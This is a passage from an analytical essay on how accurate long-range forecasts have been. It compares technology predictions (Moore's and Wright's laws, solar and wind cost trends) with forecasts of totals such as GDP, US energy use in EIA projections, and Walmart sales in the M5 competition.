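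Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, and those who hinted at them did badly. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to arrive by 2000, partly because they listed "less likely" possibilities separately and still gave some of those odds as high as five to one in favor. If they had put 90% on each of the 100 innovations and 45 happened, their Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting 50% on each.

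It is also unclear how hard the predictions were, because nobody in 1967 asked other informed people how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were. Mullins calculated that a random guess would pass 21% of the time, assuming that events could fall anywhere within a 59-year span. Under the 30% rule, the window for success averages 11 or 12 years, about a fifth of that span. But no one forecasts by picking years at random, and Muehlhauser does not find this baseline convincing. Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beat a guess, but the test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. RAND-style expert opinion scored 17%, slightly below the guess.

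A few studies can be compared with chance. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise that produced 18 predictions about mental health care, nine that something would happen and nine that something would not. Thirty years later, 13 had proved right. Someone flipping a coin would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty.

A hit rate cannot be compared directly with an economist's average error. CBO's five-year growth forecasts are off by 0.8 points on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 38% of the forecasts fall within half a point of the truth and about 68% fall within one point. CBO's hit rate is therefore about the same as the one Mullins found for technology if the margin is half a point, and almost as high as the one for Kott and Perconti's military predictions if the margin is one point.

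### Whether the record is bad

Muehlhauser concludes that it is difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Besides the problems above, most of the forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, even in the best-known exercises, neither the forecasters nor their funders checked how the forecasts turned out. And when one method appears to beat another, the studies can rarely show why, because nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random.

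Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of the same foundation, reads the evidence more favorably. People who make interesting long-range predictions often get 40% to 50% of them right, which is far from hopeless. Graders rated 21 of Asimov's predictions as difficult because they went beyond existing trends or were oddly detailed, and 10 of those came true. Karnofsky agrees that many of these forecasters were overconfident, but treats this as a separate failing, partly because few people at the time routinely stated probabilities.

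Accuracy also varied between forecasters in the same data. Only one of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions came true. Kurzweil, who thought the cost of computing was predictable, made predictions in 1999 for 2009 that were roughly half true, about as good a record as Asimov's. Of his predictions for 2019, 52% were false, and together with the mostly false ones they outnumbered the true and mostly true ones by almost three to one.

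Karnofsky makes a good case that some people predicted non-obvious inventions decades ahead. However, the difficulty ratings are shaky because the raters already knew how things had turned out, and inventions tend to look less surprising once they exist. The sample is also small. This evidence suggests that good forecasters of technology have some skill, but no one can calculate how much, so we can't compare their accuracy with that of GDP forecasts.

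### The wrong invention and the wrong date

A prediction can fail because the event never happens or because it happens at a different time. Experts in Japan's 1992 survey expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, but none had appeared when Yokoo's panels checked in 2009. Experts surveyed in early 1997 expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but within weeks scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. The 1971 survey had been much closer, with a forecast that laboratory animals would be cloned from body cells in 2000. Yokoo suggests that Delphi surveys hide the views of a far-sighted minority because they publish the median answer.

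Some predicted dates kept moving later. In 1977 Japanese experts expected doctors to have practical ways of stopping cancer from spreading by 1993. In 1992 they expected this in 2007 or 2011 (the survey listed the topic under two fields). In 2009 they expected a drug by 2023 and its general use by 2032. Each time, the predicted date was roughly 15 to 20 years away.

In other cases, experts correctly predicted what people would want to do but not which technology they would use to do it. Experts in the 1992 survey expected ISDN, a type of digital telephone network, to connect almost every country by 2004, but other technologies took its place. Yet every survey since 1971 had included predictions, without using the word "internet", that people would exchange information, book travel or buy goods through networks.

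Mullins's figures allow a rough count of the two failures. Leaving out 12 extreme cases, the 423 remaining forecasts on all subjects divide as follows:

| Outcome | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Came true within the allowed window | 152 | 36% |
| Came true too early or too late | 84 | 20% |
| Did not come true | 187 | 44% |

Forecasts were wrong about the event more than twice as often as about only the date. Among those that came true at all, the predicted year was off by about six years on average.

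Mullins found that forecasters' dates were too early about as often as they were too late, and so did Fye and colleagues. But neither could measure a timing error for an event that hadn't happened yet. A cure that experts expected in 1993 and that still doesn't exist counts as a failed prediction, though it may just be very late. Forecasters are therefore probably more optimistic about dates than these findings suggest.

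The allowance for timing also affects comparisons between short and long forecasts. Mullins found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead passed about as often as ten-year forecasts, 36% against 34%. However, the rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine, so similar pass rates don't show that the longer forecasts came as close to the right date. Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found that success fell steeply as the horizon lengthened, so it remains unclear how much accuracy depends on the horizon.

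The two studies' findings on experts also differ. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's data, only 19 of 58 forecasts based on expert opinion came true at all, compared with 52 of 78 based on numerical trends. But nearly all of the 58 come from RAND's 1964 study, so the low success rate may reflect one unlucky or overambitious group.

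### Totals and inventions under one rule

Mullins also graded economic forecasts, which did worst of the six subjects. Only 17 of 91 (about 19%) passed, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population. The economic forecasts included predictions of countries' gross national product, an older measure similar to GDP. Taken at face value, these results contradict the premise that totals are easier to forecast than technologies.

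The 30% rule, however, makes slow-growing totals difficult to forecast successfully. Suppose an economist predicts that a country's output will double in 20 years, which requires growth of about 3.5% a year. If output grows by 2.5% a year instead, it doubles in 28 years. The forecast fails because the allowed window ends at 26 years, yet the economist missed annual growth by only one percentage point, about the usual error over two to five years. About half of the forecasts also came from scenario exercises, which did worse than trends or models across all subjects combined. Mullins's result therefore shows that the ranking of economists and engineers can reverse when the target becomes a date, not that economists' numbers are less accurate than engineers'.

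Two studies bear more directly on the idea of forecasting a technology through its effects. Wise found that Americans' predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. Arb Research's grades for the three science fiction writers point the same way:

| Writer | Right about what technology could do | Right about its interaction with the economy or culture |
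|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

An invention's effects depend on both the invention and how people use it, so there are more ways to predict them wrongly. These predictions were mostly about how people would live and work, not economic totals, and a GDP forecast can still be accurate if many such errors cancel out. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that an invention's effects are generally easier to foresee than the invention itself.

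The clearest difference in these studies is that forecasts about computing and related technologies were more accurate than others. Albright's panel judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communications correct, but less than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's graders gave predictions about sensing, computing and communication an average score of 0.87, and those about weapons, armor and vehicles 0.65. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others but could not explain why. In Japan, the share of topics that were fully realized was high in information technology and low in transport and energy.

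Generous wording may explain part of this. One of Kahn and Wiener's four best-rated forecasts was of cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", and several technologies could have fulfilled it. Albright thinks the reason is that the cost of computing and communications was already falling steadily in 1967 while their capabilities rose, so anyone who extended those trends could see roughly where they led. Kott and Perconti think the reasons are "far from obvious". If Albright is right, these inventions were predictable because forecasters could measure a steady trend, as they can with GDP in ordinary years.

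## Technologies whose cost or performance follows a steady trend

If Albright is right about computing, people in 1967 could have foreseen cheap, powerful computers by assuming that costs would keep falling. Researchers have since tested this kind of forecast on dozens of technologies by hindcasting, which means extending the trend as it stood at a past date and comparing the result with what happened. For technologies with a price record, the method works well enough to weaken premise 1. Its errors are sometimes as small as those of GDP forecasts and sometimes many times larger, but a forecaster can estimate their likely size in advance.

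### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for a more general claim, that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(*μt*)

Here *μ* is the yearly rate of change, and a *μ* of −0.10 means a fall of about 10% a year.

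In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making airplanes, proposed that cost depends on experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

If *w* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

Under Wright's law, a government can make solar panels cheaper by paying for more of them, while under Moore's law the cost falls with time, however many are made. The two laws still give the same forecast whenever production grows at a constant rate. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and the data fit both laws equally well. If production then slows so that doubling takes six years, Wright's law implies a fall of less than 4% a year, while Moore's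 law still implies about 7%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law was almost as accurate because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's. When one law led to a large error, the other usually did too, in the same direction.

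Even this small lead may overstate the value of Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production. Researchers who test the law on past data already know how many units were made, but a real forecaster has to predict that too.

### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a Moore's law forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

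this year's log cost = last year's log cost + *μ* + a random shock

In this model a shock is permanent. If a shortage raises the price by 15%, the price resumes its usual decline from the higher level and doesn't drop back to the old trend line. The method has five steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the cost in *m* + 1 consecutive years, which gives *m* yearly changes.
2. Average those changes to estimate *μ*. The years in between cancel out, so only the first and last costs matter.
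3. Calculate *K*, the standard deviation of the yearly changes, which measures how far a typical year departs from the average.
4. Forecast the log cost *t* years ahead as the latest log cost plus *μt*.
5. Estimate the variance of the error (its average square) as *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*).

The first term in step 5, *t*, comes from the shocks, since each future year adds another. The second, *t*²/*m*, comes from the estimate of *μ*. An average of only *m* changes is slightly wrong, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the *t* years. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the mistake about the trend becomes the larger source of error. The square root of the variance gives the typical error:

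| Horizon | Typical error with 5 yearly changes (multiples of *K*) | Typical error with 33 yearly changes (multiples of *K*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 5.7 |

(The table leaves out the extra uncertainty from having to estimate *K* itself.)

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, or modules. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and 33 yearly changes gave a *μ* of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 is $0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30. By the formula in step 5, the typical error in the log cost is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or 0.54. An unusually good or bad year for costs tends to be followed by another of the same kind. When Farmer and Lafond allow for this, the typical error rises to 0.73, which gives a 95% chance that the 2023 price lies between $0.07 and $1.26.

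Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical module cost in 2023 at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The central forecast was about 30% too high, while a no-change forecast would have been three and a half times the actual cost. The method succeeded here, but a single outcome is a weak test of a forecast range that runs from less than a tenth of the 2013 price to one and a half times that price.

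### Testing the method on the past

Hindcasts provide better evidence. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including transistors, beer, polyester and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every possible starting year, they used six years of data to forecast costs in each later year, up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the horizon much as step 5 implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Allowing for runs of good and bad years closed that gap. Farmer and Lafond chose the size of this allowance to fit the errors, so the match is partly a result of that choice, but a single value fitted all 20 horizons. The records include several lasting changes in trend, but these were not large or common enough to spoil the overall result. Forecasts improved as the researchers used more years of data,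 up to at least 16, which suggests that most trends were fairly stable. Beyond 11 years, there were signs that costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast.

Their estimates allow a rough comparison with GDP. The three technology rows in the table below show the average error that the method implies for forecasts five years ahead. The GDP row is based on CBO's past five-year forecasts, which missed the level of GDP by about 4%, and assumes growth of 2.5% a year.

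| Target | Average change a year | Average error five years ahead | Average error of a no-change forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP | +2.5% | 4% | 13% | 0.7 |
| US milk | −2% | 5% | 11% | 0.5 |
| Solar modules | −10% | a factor of 1.5 | a factor of 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Transistors | −39% | a factor of 1.8 | a factor of 12 | 0.8 |

(Skill here is based on errors in logarithms.)

Forecasts of the cost of milk have about the same percentage error as forecasts of GDP. Forecasts of transistor costs have a much larger error than either, but slightly more skill than forecasts of GDP. Forecasts of solar module costs have both a larger error and less skill than forecasts of GDP. A technology's skill score in this table depends mostly on how large its steady trend is compared with its yearly noise, *K*. In an average year, the cost of transistors fell by about twice *K*, and the cost of solar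 modules fell by only two-thirds of *K*.

Across the 53 technologies, those whose costs fell faster also tended to have a larger *K*, meaning that their progress was less regular. The cost of DNA sequencing, which Kurzweil thought he could predict, fell the fastest and had by far the most noise. Its *μ* was −0.84 and its *K* was 0.83, so in a typical year the cost might have fallen by anywhere from almost nothing to 80%.

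### Trends against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with extrapolations from the same period, generated using versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. They scored both against actual costs in 2019, over horizons of at most ten years.

The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research center. The models' ranges, meant to leave out only the top and bottom 5% of possibilities, also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. In a separate set of forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges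 than the models, which suggests the experts were overconfident.

For five of the six technologies, both methods' central forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces had sped up progress across the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are closer to one test than to six independent ones. The researchers also warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

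Expert forecasts and trend extrapolation can both miss by a wide margin, as wind power shows. In 2015, researchers at Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, asked experts about its future cost. By 2019 and 2020, costs were below the level to which the experts had given a 10% chance. Extending the old trend would also have failed, because over five years the cost of electricity from onshore wind fell by 35% to 46% for each doubling of production, two to four times the long-run rate.

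Experts sometimes expect too much progress. Farmer and Lafond cite a study which found that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

### Trends that bend

Each part of a technology can follow a steady trend even when the whole does not. Baumgärtner and Farmer collected about 20,000 data points on solar and wind costs across more than 60 countries and forecast each part separately. Both the price of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar farm have fallen by about 12% a year. The price of wind turbines has fallen by 4% a year, but the cost of installing them has not fallen in four decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to put up.

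Suppose a turbine costs 100 and gets 4% cheaper each year, while its installation cost stays at 50. In the first year the total falls by 2.7%. After 30 years the turbine costs 29 and the total falls by only 1.5% a year, although neither trend has changed. For this reason Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off near $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect it to reach about $43 by 2050, when solar power would cost about $8.

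The solar forecast assumes that the Moore's law trend continues. But if solar and wind kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. With slower growth, Wright's law gives a solar cost of $12 to $15 in 2050. Nobody knows which law's forecast is better, because production grew roughly exponentially in all of Nagy and colleagues' data.

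Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, studied how growth slows in 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, whose use had followed an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when they started from 5% of the final level and looked decades ahead. Their central forecast for solar power in 2050 is 85 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 18 to 290. The central figure is about equal to all the useful energy the world consumes today.

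Simpler ways of fitting an S-curve can be badly biased. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard methods tend to underestimate the final level, sometimes even after a technology has completed 30% of its rise.

Learning rates can also change. The cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds a structural break around 2010, after which each doubling of the total weight launched cut the cost by a larger percentage. A forecast that extended the earlier curve would have overestimated launch costs in the 2020s.

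### Technologies without a usable record

All of these methods need past data, and the less there is, the less certain the forecast. With six years of data and a 20-year horizon, the typical error is ten times *K*. For a technology as noisy as solar modules, that is a factor of about four and a half in either direction. Allowing for runs of good and bad years would make the error larger.

Forecasters may not even know which formula to use for a technology that hardly anyone makes yet. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Even with the same assumed rate of learning, its projections differed substantially depending on whether makers of different designs, or in different regions, learn from one another.

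One partial solution is to ask experts about the technology itself instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much builders must adapt it to each site. Analysts then assign the design the range of learning rates seen in similar technologies. In a test against past costs for onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs, but all three technologies had reached the market.

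The collections also favor technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which excludes anything that failed early. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen, judging this from each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by an average of about 14% a year over 20 years of data. Removing half of the remaining 53 at random barely changed the results, but this test could not detect a bias that all 53 shared. The S-curve study included only mature technologies, so its accuracy applies to technologies that go on to spread widely.

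Most of the series also track the cost of a unit, even when the unit itself changes. Television sets improved greatly, but Farmer and Lafond's data include only their price. A series on the price of televisions begins only once people can buy one, so it could not have helped anyone predict the invention of television.

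## Totals and parts forecast by the same people: energy and retail sales

When economists forecast GDP and engineers forecast inventions, any difference in accuracy could come from the targets or from the forecasters, who use different methods, horizons and data. A fairer test is to compare forecasts of a total and its parts made by the same people. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, has made such forecasts since 1994 with a single computer model, which it revises often. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* covers everything from the country's total energy use to the output of its solar panels, and the agency later publishes the forecasts' errors.

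### The agency's record

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the main projection in each edition with what happened up to 2021. It gives the average absolute error for each quantity as a percentage of the outcome:

| Quantity | Average absolute error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
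| Nuclear power | 3.9% | 63% |
| Hydroelectric power | 7.4% | 73% |
| Power from natural gas | 19.8% | 8% |
| Wind power | 29.4% | 16% |
| Solar power | 46.2% | 20% |
| Power from coal | 48.8% | 98% |
| Electricity price | 9.8% | 32% |
| Price of imported oil | 45.6% | 33% |
| Price of gas for power plants | 46.9% | 58% |

(Prices are adjusted for inflation. The six rows on sources of power cover only the editions from 2007 on, and the others go back to 1994.)

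The two totals at the top look much easier to forecast than wind and solar power. The true gap is even wider, because the averages for the totals include older editions, whose errors had more time to grow. For editions from 2007 on, the average error in EIA's yearly figures was about 5% for total energy use and 4% for electricity sales. The error for solar power was about ten times as large.

The other rows don't fit a division between totals and technologies. Nuclear and hydroelectric power are technologies, and the agency projected them about as well as the totals. Coal power is an old technology too, but it had the largest error of the six sources. The oil price is an economic variable rather than a technology, yet its error was as large as solar power's.

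Projections of one national total, net petroleum imports (imports minus exports), were off by 488% on average, far worse than anything in the table. The error was so large because net imports are a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose a country uses 100 units of oil and produces 90, so it imports 10. A forecaster who expects it to use 105 and produce 80 is wrong by 5% about use and 11% about production, but by 150% about imports.

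The quantities that EIA projected well mostly change slowly. The agency explains that energy use changes slowly because cars, appliances and industrial machines are expensive and last a long time. Nuclear plants run close to full power for decades, and their yearly output stayed between 769 and 809 billion kilowatt-hours from 2006 to 2021. Solar output, by contrast, rose from 1 billion to 164 billion kilowatt-hours over the same years.

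Percentages also make the solar projections look better than they were, because a projection that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be. The 2010 edition projected 18.7 billion kilowatt-hours of solar power for 2021, and the outcome was almost nine times as much, an error of 89%. The same edition's projection for coal power was 2.4 times the outcome, an error of 136%. Coal was still the bigger mistake in kilowatt-hours. The average miss was 513 billion for coal and 38 billion for solar, and the solar miss was about 1% of the electricity sold in a year.

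The agency also reports the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon, which is even more misleading. Ten years after the first projected year, all six solar power projections were too low by similar amounts, between 81% and 95%, so the standard deviation of their errors is only 0.06. Total energy use has a larger standard deviation, 0.08, so solar power wrongly appears easier to forecast.

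### Compared with no change

EIA does not compare its projections with a simple baseline, but its tables contain the figures needed to do so. For each edition from 1995 to 2013, one can compare the projection for ten years after the last full year of data with a forecast of no change from that year. For the 2005 edition, that means comparing the projection for 2013 with the 2003 figure.

The 19 projections of total energy use were off by 9.7% on average, and the no-change forecasts by 4.1%, which gives the agency a skill of about −1.3. For solar power, the six editions from 2008 to 2013 were off by 82% and the no-change forecasts by 98%, a skill of 0.16. The agency's error was much smaller for total energy use than for solar power, but its skill was higher for solar power, although a forecast of no growth in solar power is easy to beat.

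Trend extrapolation is a harder baseline to beat for solar power. Output grew by about 41% a year from 2006 to 2011, and continuing that trend would have given roughly 175 billion kilowatt-hours for 2021, close to the actual 164 billion. The agency's 2013 edition projected 38 billion. The trend's close match was partly luck, since the same method applied one year later gives about 360 billion. But that is too high by a factor of 2.2, a smaller error than the agency's, which was too low by a factor of 4.4.

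EIA's earlier projections of total energy use were much more accurate than its later ones. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* (2005), which covered editions from 1982 on, gave an average error of 2.1% for total energy use and 2.4% for electricity sales. The ten-year projections in the 1995 to 1997 editions came within about 3% of the outcome, while those in the 2001 to 2005 editions were 18% to 21% too high.

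US energy use stopped growing in the mid-2000s, but the agency kept projecting growth. In its 2005 edition, it projected that the country would use 126.5 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) in 2021. The country used 97.3, slightly less than the 100.1 it used in 2004. A reader of the agency's evaluation in 2005 would have had good reason to trust its projections of the total, even though they were about to go wrong.

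### Shale gas, solar costs and unchanged laws

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains the agency's errors. From about 2008, drillers learned to get much more gas out of shale by using longer horizontal wells and better fracturing. Gas became cheaper than EIA had assumed, and in the mid-2010s it displaced coal in power plants. The costs of wind and solar power also fell rapidly, Congress repeatedly extended tax credits for both, and many states required utilities to buy renewable power.

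Total energy use came in below the projections for other reasons. The economy grew slowly after the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic cut travel, activity shifted toward industries that need less energy, and new rules made buildings and appliances more efficient.

Errors in different rows of the table therefore often share a cause. For example, anyone who failed to foresee productive shale wells would also have been wrong about gas prices, gas power, coal power and gas imports.

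Defenders of the agency can object that its projections were never meant as forecasts. The main projection, long called the Reference case, assumes that laws stay as they are and that tax credits expire on schedule. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) renames it the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warns readers not to regard it as the most likely case. A forecaster who assumed that Congress would renew the tax credits would have projected more wind and solar power.

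This objection is fair for wind and solar power, but it only partly excuses the errors. In Berkeley Lab's 2015 survey, wind experts who were free to guess also underestimated how fast costs would fall. The objection also applies to the total, because later efficiency rules held down energy use. It explains much less about gas and coal, since no change in the law made shale wells so productive. In some years, gas production exceeded even the agency's projections for a case that assumed more plentiful resources and faster technical progress.

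### Errors that cancel

Power plants have to produce about as much electricity as customers use, so if the model overestimates one source it tends to underestimate others. The 2010 edition's projections for 2021 are a good example:

| Source | Projected (billion kWh) | Actual (billion kWh) | Error (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2,117 | 899 | +1,218 |
| Natural gas | 762 | 1,575 | −813 |
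| Nuclear | 885 | 778 | +107 |
| Hydroelectric | 300 | 260 | +40 |
| Wind | 199 | 380 | −181 |
| Solar | 19 | 164 | −145 |
| All six | 4,282 | 4,056 | +226 |

The six errors add up to about 2,500 billion kilowatt-hours if their signs are ignored, but the projected total was off by only 226 billion, or 6%. The agency missed the rise of shale gas and solar power, which added little error to the total because gas and solar plants mostly replaced coal plants.

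Energy use by sector has a similar history. Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, studied five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998. The average error for total energy use was 0.1%, but forecasts were too high by an average of 5.9% for industry and too low by 4.5% for transportation. The 0.1% average overstates the accuracy because forecasts that were too high offset those that were too low. Winebrake and Sakva found no evidence that the sector forecasts had improved over two decades. Sakva (2005), in *Evaluation of errors in national energy forecasts*, found errors of up to 250% for energy prices.

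Errors can also cancel when a forecaster multiplies two quantities. Energy use equals GDP times energy intensity, which is the energy used per dollar of GDP. *Accuracy of past projections of US energy consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2005) found that projections of energy use 10 to 13 years ahead had an average error of about 4%. Yet at horizons of ten years or more, projections of GDP were more than 15% too high and projections of energy intensity were more than 15% too low. For example, a GDP forecast that is 18% too high and an intensity forecast that is 18% too low give an energy forecast that is only 3% too low (1.18 × 0.82 = 0.97). The agency forecast energy use well despite a poor forecast of GDP, which is itself a total.

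Nothing guarantees that the parts will err in opposite directions. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, looked at 14 fuels and sectors, and the study found that the errors for each tended to run the same way over time, by as much as 7% a year. In the agency's 2022 review, most projections were too high for all four sectors:

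| Sector | Average absolute error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 7.0% | 67% |
| Commercial buildings | 7.2% | 57% |
| Industry | 11.2% | 83% |
| Transportation | 11.6% | 79% |

The four errors average 9.3%, almost the same as the 9.2% error for total energy use. Growth slowed in every sector, so adding the sectors up did little to reduce the error.

### Four weeks of sales at Walmart

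Retail sales allow the same comparison, with thousands of forecasters instead of one agency and a horizon of weeks instead of decades. In the 2020 M5 competition, 5,507 teams forecast the daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores for four weeks of 2016. They had more than five years of past sales, plus prices and a calendar of holidays and other events. Each team submitted forecasts for every product in every store, and the organizers added these up into forecasts for departments, stores, states and all sales together (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*).

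The organizers divided each forecast's root mean square error by the typical past day-to-day change in the same sales figure. A score of 1 means the forecast missed by about as much as sales usually changed from one day to the next. The strongest baseline was exponential smoothing, which averages past sales, gives recent days more weight, and allows for trends and weekly patterns.

| Sales of | No-change forecast | Exponential smoothing | Winning team | Winner's skill against smoothing |
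|---|---|---|---|---|
| All products in all ten stores | 1.967 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 0.53 |
| One department in all stores | 1.914 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.34 |
| All products in one store | 1.880 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 0.31 |
| One product in all stores | 1.479 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 0.05 |
| One product in one store | 1.253 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.03 |

At Walmart, unlike in the energy projections, forecasters had both smaller errors and more skill on the total than on single products. On average, the top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by 40% on total sales and by about 3% on single products. Makridakis and colleagues think this is because trends and seasonal patterns dominate the total, while many products sell only now and then in any one store, largely by chance. Errors for total sales stayed fairly steady over the four weeks, while those for single products grew.

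The error on total sales is low partly because the weekly shopping pattern is easy to predict. A forecast that repeated the figure from the same day of the previous week had an error score of 0.560 for total sales, compared with 1.967 for one that repeated the previous day's figure. For one product in one store, using the previous week's figure only lowered the score from 1.253 to 1.176.

Kolassa (2021) stresses in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that only 7.5% of the teams beat the simple method, exponential smoothing, overall, and that even the winner was more accurate than it on just 58.5% of the individual sales series. Walmart's sales may also be easier to forecast than those of most retailers, because it keeps prices low all year and runs few promotions.

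Some of the leading teams' advantage on total sales was probably luck, since the test covered only one such series over 28 days. The best score for total sales, 0.162, came from a team that finished 28th overall. The competition's runner-up scored 0.186 for total sales but beat exponential smoothing on only 6.7% of the series, which Kolassa attributes partly to its whole-number forecasts. Four weeks of ordinary trading are also too short to include a change like the one in US energy use after the mid-2000s.

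## Why totals are easier to forecast, and when they stop being so

The Walmart teams did better on total sales than on single products, but EIA's ten-year projections of total energy use did worse than a no-change forecast. So a quantity isn't easy to forecast just because it is a total. According to Premise 2 of the argument, the advantage comes from identifiable features of totals. Four are good candidates: errors in the parts cancel, totals change slowly, most parts are too small to matter much, and agencies measure totals often and by fixed rules. All four are real, but some totals lack them and some technologies have them.

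### Errors that cancel

Suppose a total has *n* equal parts, the forecast for each part typically misses by *s*, and the errors of any two parts have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always move together. The average error across the parts, which is also the percentage error in the total, then has a variance of

*s*² × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*)

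The first term comes from what is peculiar to each part, and it shrinks toward zero as the number of parts grows. The second comes from what the parts have in common, and no number of parts will remove it. If each part typically misses by 10%, the typical error in the total (the square root of the variance) is:

| Number of parts | Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | Slightly related errors (*r* = 0.2) |
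|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 4.5% |

Adding up more parts makes a total much easier to forecast when the errors in the parts are unrelated, but when the errors are slightly related, going beyond 100 parts helps very little. In a recession, households, banks and employers all cut back at about the same time, so adding up the millions of separate decisions behind GDP does little to cancel forecast errors. This is one reason forecasters who do well in ordinary years miss nearly all recessions a year ahead.

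Even a tiny correlation between firms matters in a large economy. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) found that each of the 100 largest US firms' growth in sales per worker typically varied by 12% a year, with a correlation between firms of only 0.023. If a million equal-sized firms each varied by 12% independently, their average growth would vary by just 0.012% a year. With a correlation of 0.023, it would vary by 1.8%, more than the roughly 1% that Gabaix cites as the usual size of swings in GDP.

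Errors can also be negatively correlated, as they were for coal and gas power in EIA's projections. With six equal sources and a correlation of −0.2 between their errors, the formula gives a variance of zero for the error in the total, so a forecaster could get the total exactly right while being wrong about every source. But substitution between sources doesn't reduce the error in the total when customers want less electricity than the forecaster expected.

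Adding up the parts also preserves any movement they share. Forecasters could predict the weekly shopping pattern that Walmart's products shared, but they can't predict national booms and slumps more than a few months ahead.

### Stocks that change slowly

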